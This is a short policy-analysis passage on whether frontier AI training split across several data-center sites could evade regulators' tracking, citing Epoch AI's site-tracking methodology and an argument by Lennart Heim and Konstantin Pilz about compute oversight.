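Splitting a frontier run across several sites would make the run harder to trace but would not hide the sites. The sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW design draw 300 to 800 MW each, well above the roughly 100 MW at which Epoch AI starts to track data centers. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports and social media posts. It estimates that its list of 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that governments could still keep track, because only about a dozen companies own enough compute for frontier training. Fiber construction between sites would also be visible. However, a satellite image of a 500 MW site doesn't show whether its chips are training one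 model with 20 other sites, serving users or doing both. A rule that applied only to sites above a certain size could therefore miss a very large run, so regulators would need records of each company's total compute and of how it uses its sites together. Reinforcement learning could weaken oversight further, because it can use smaller sites and ordinary network links, which are harder to notice.
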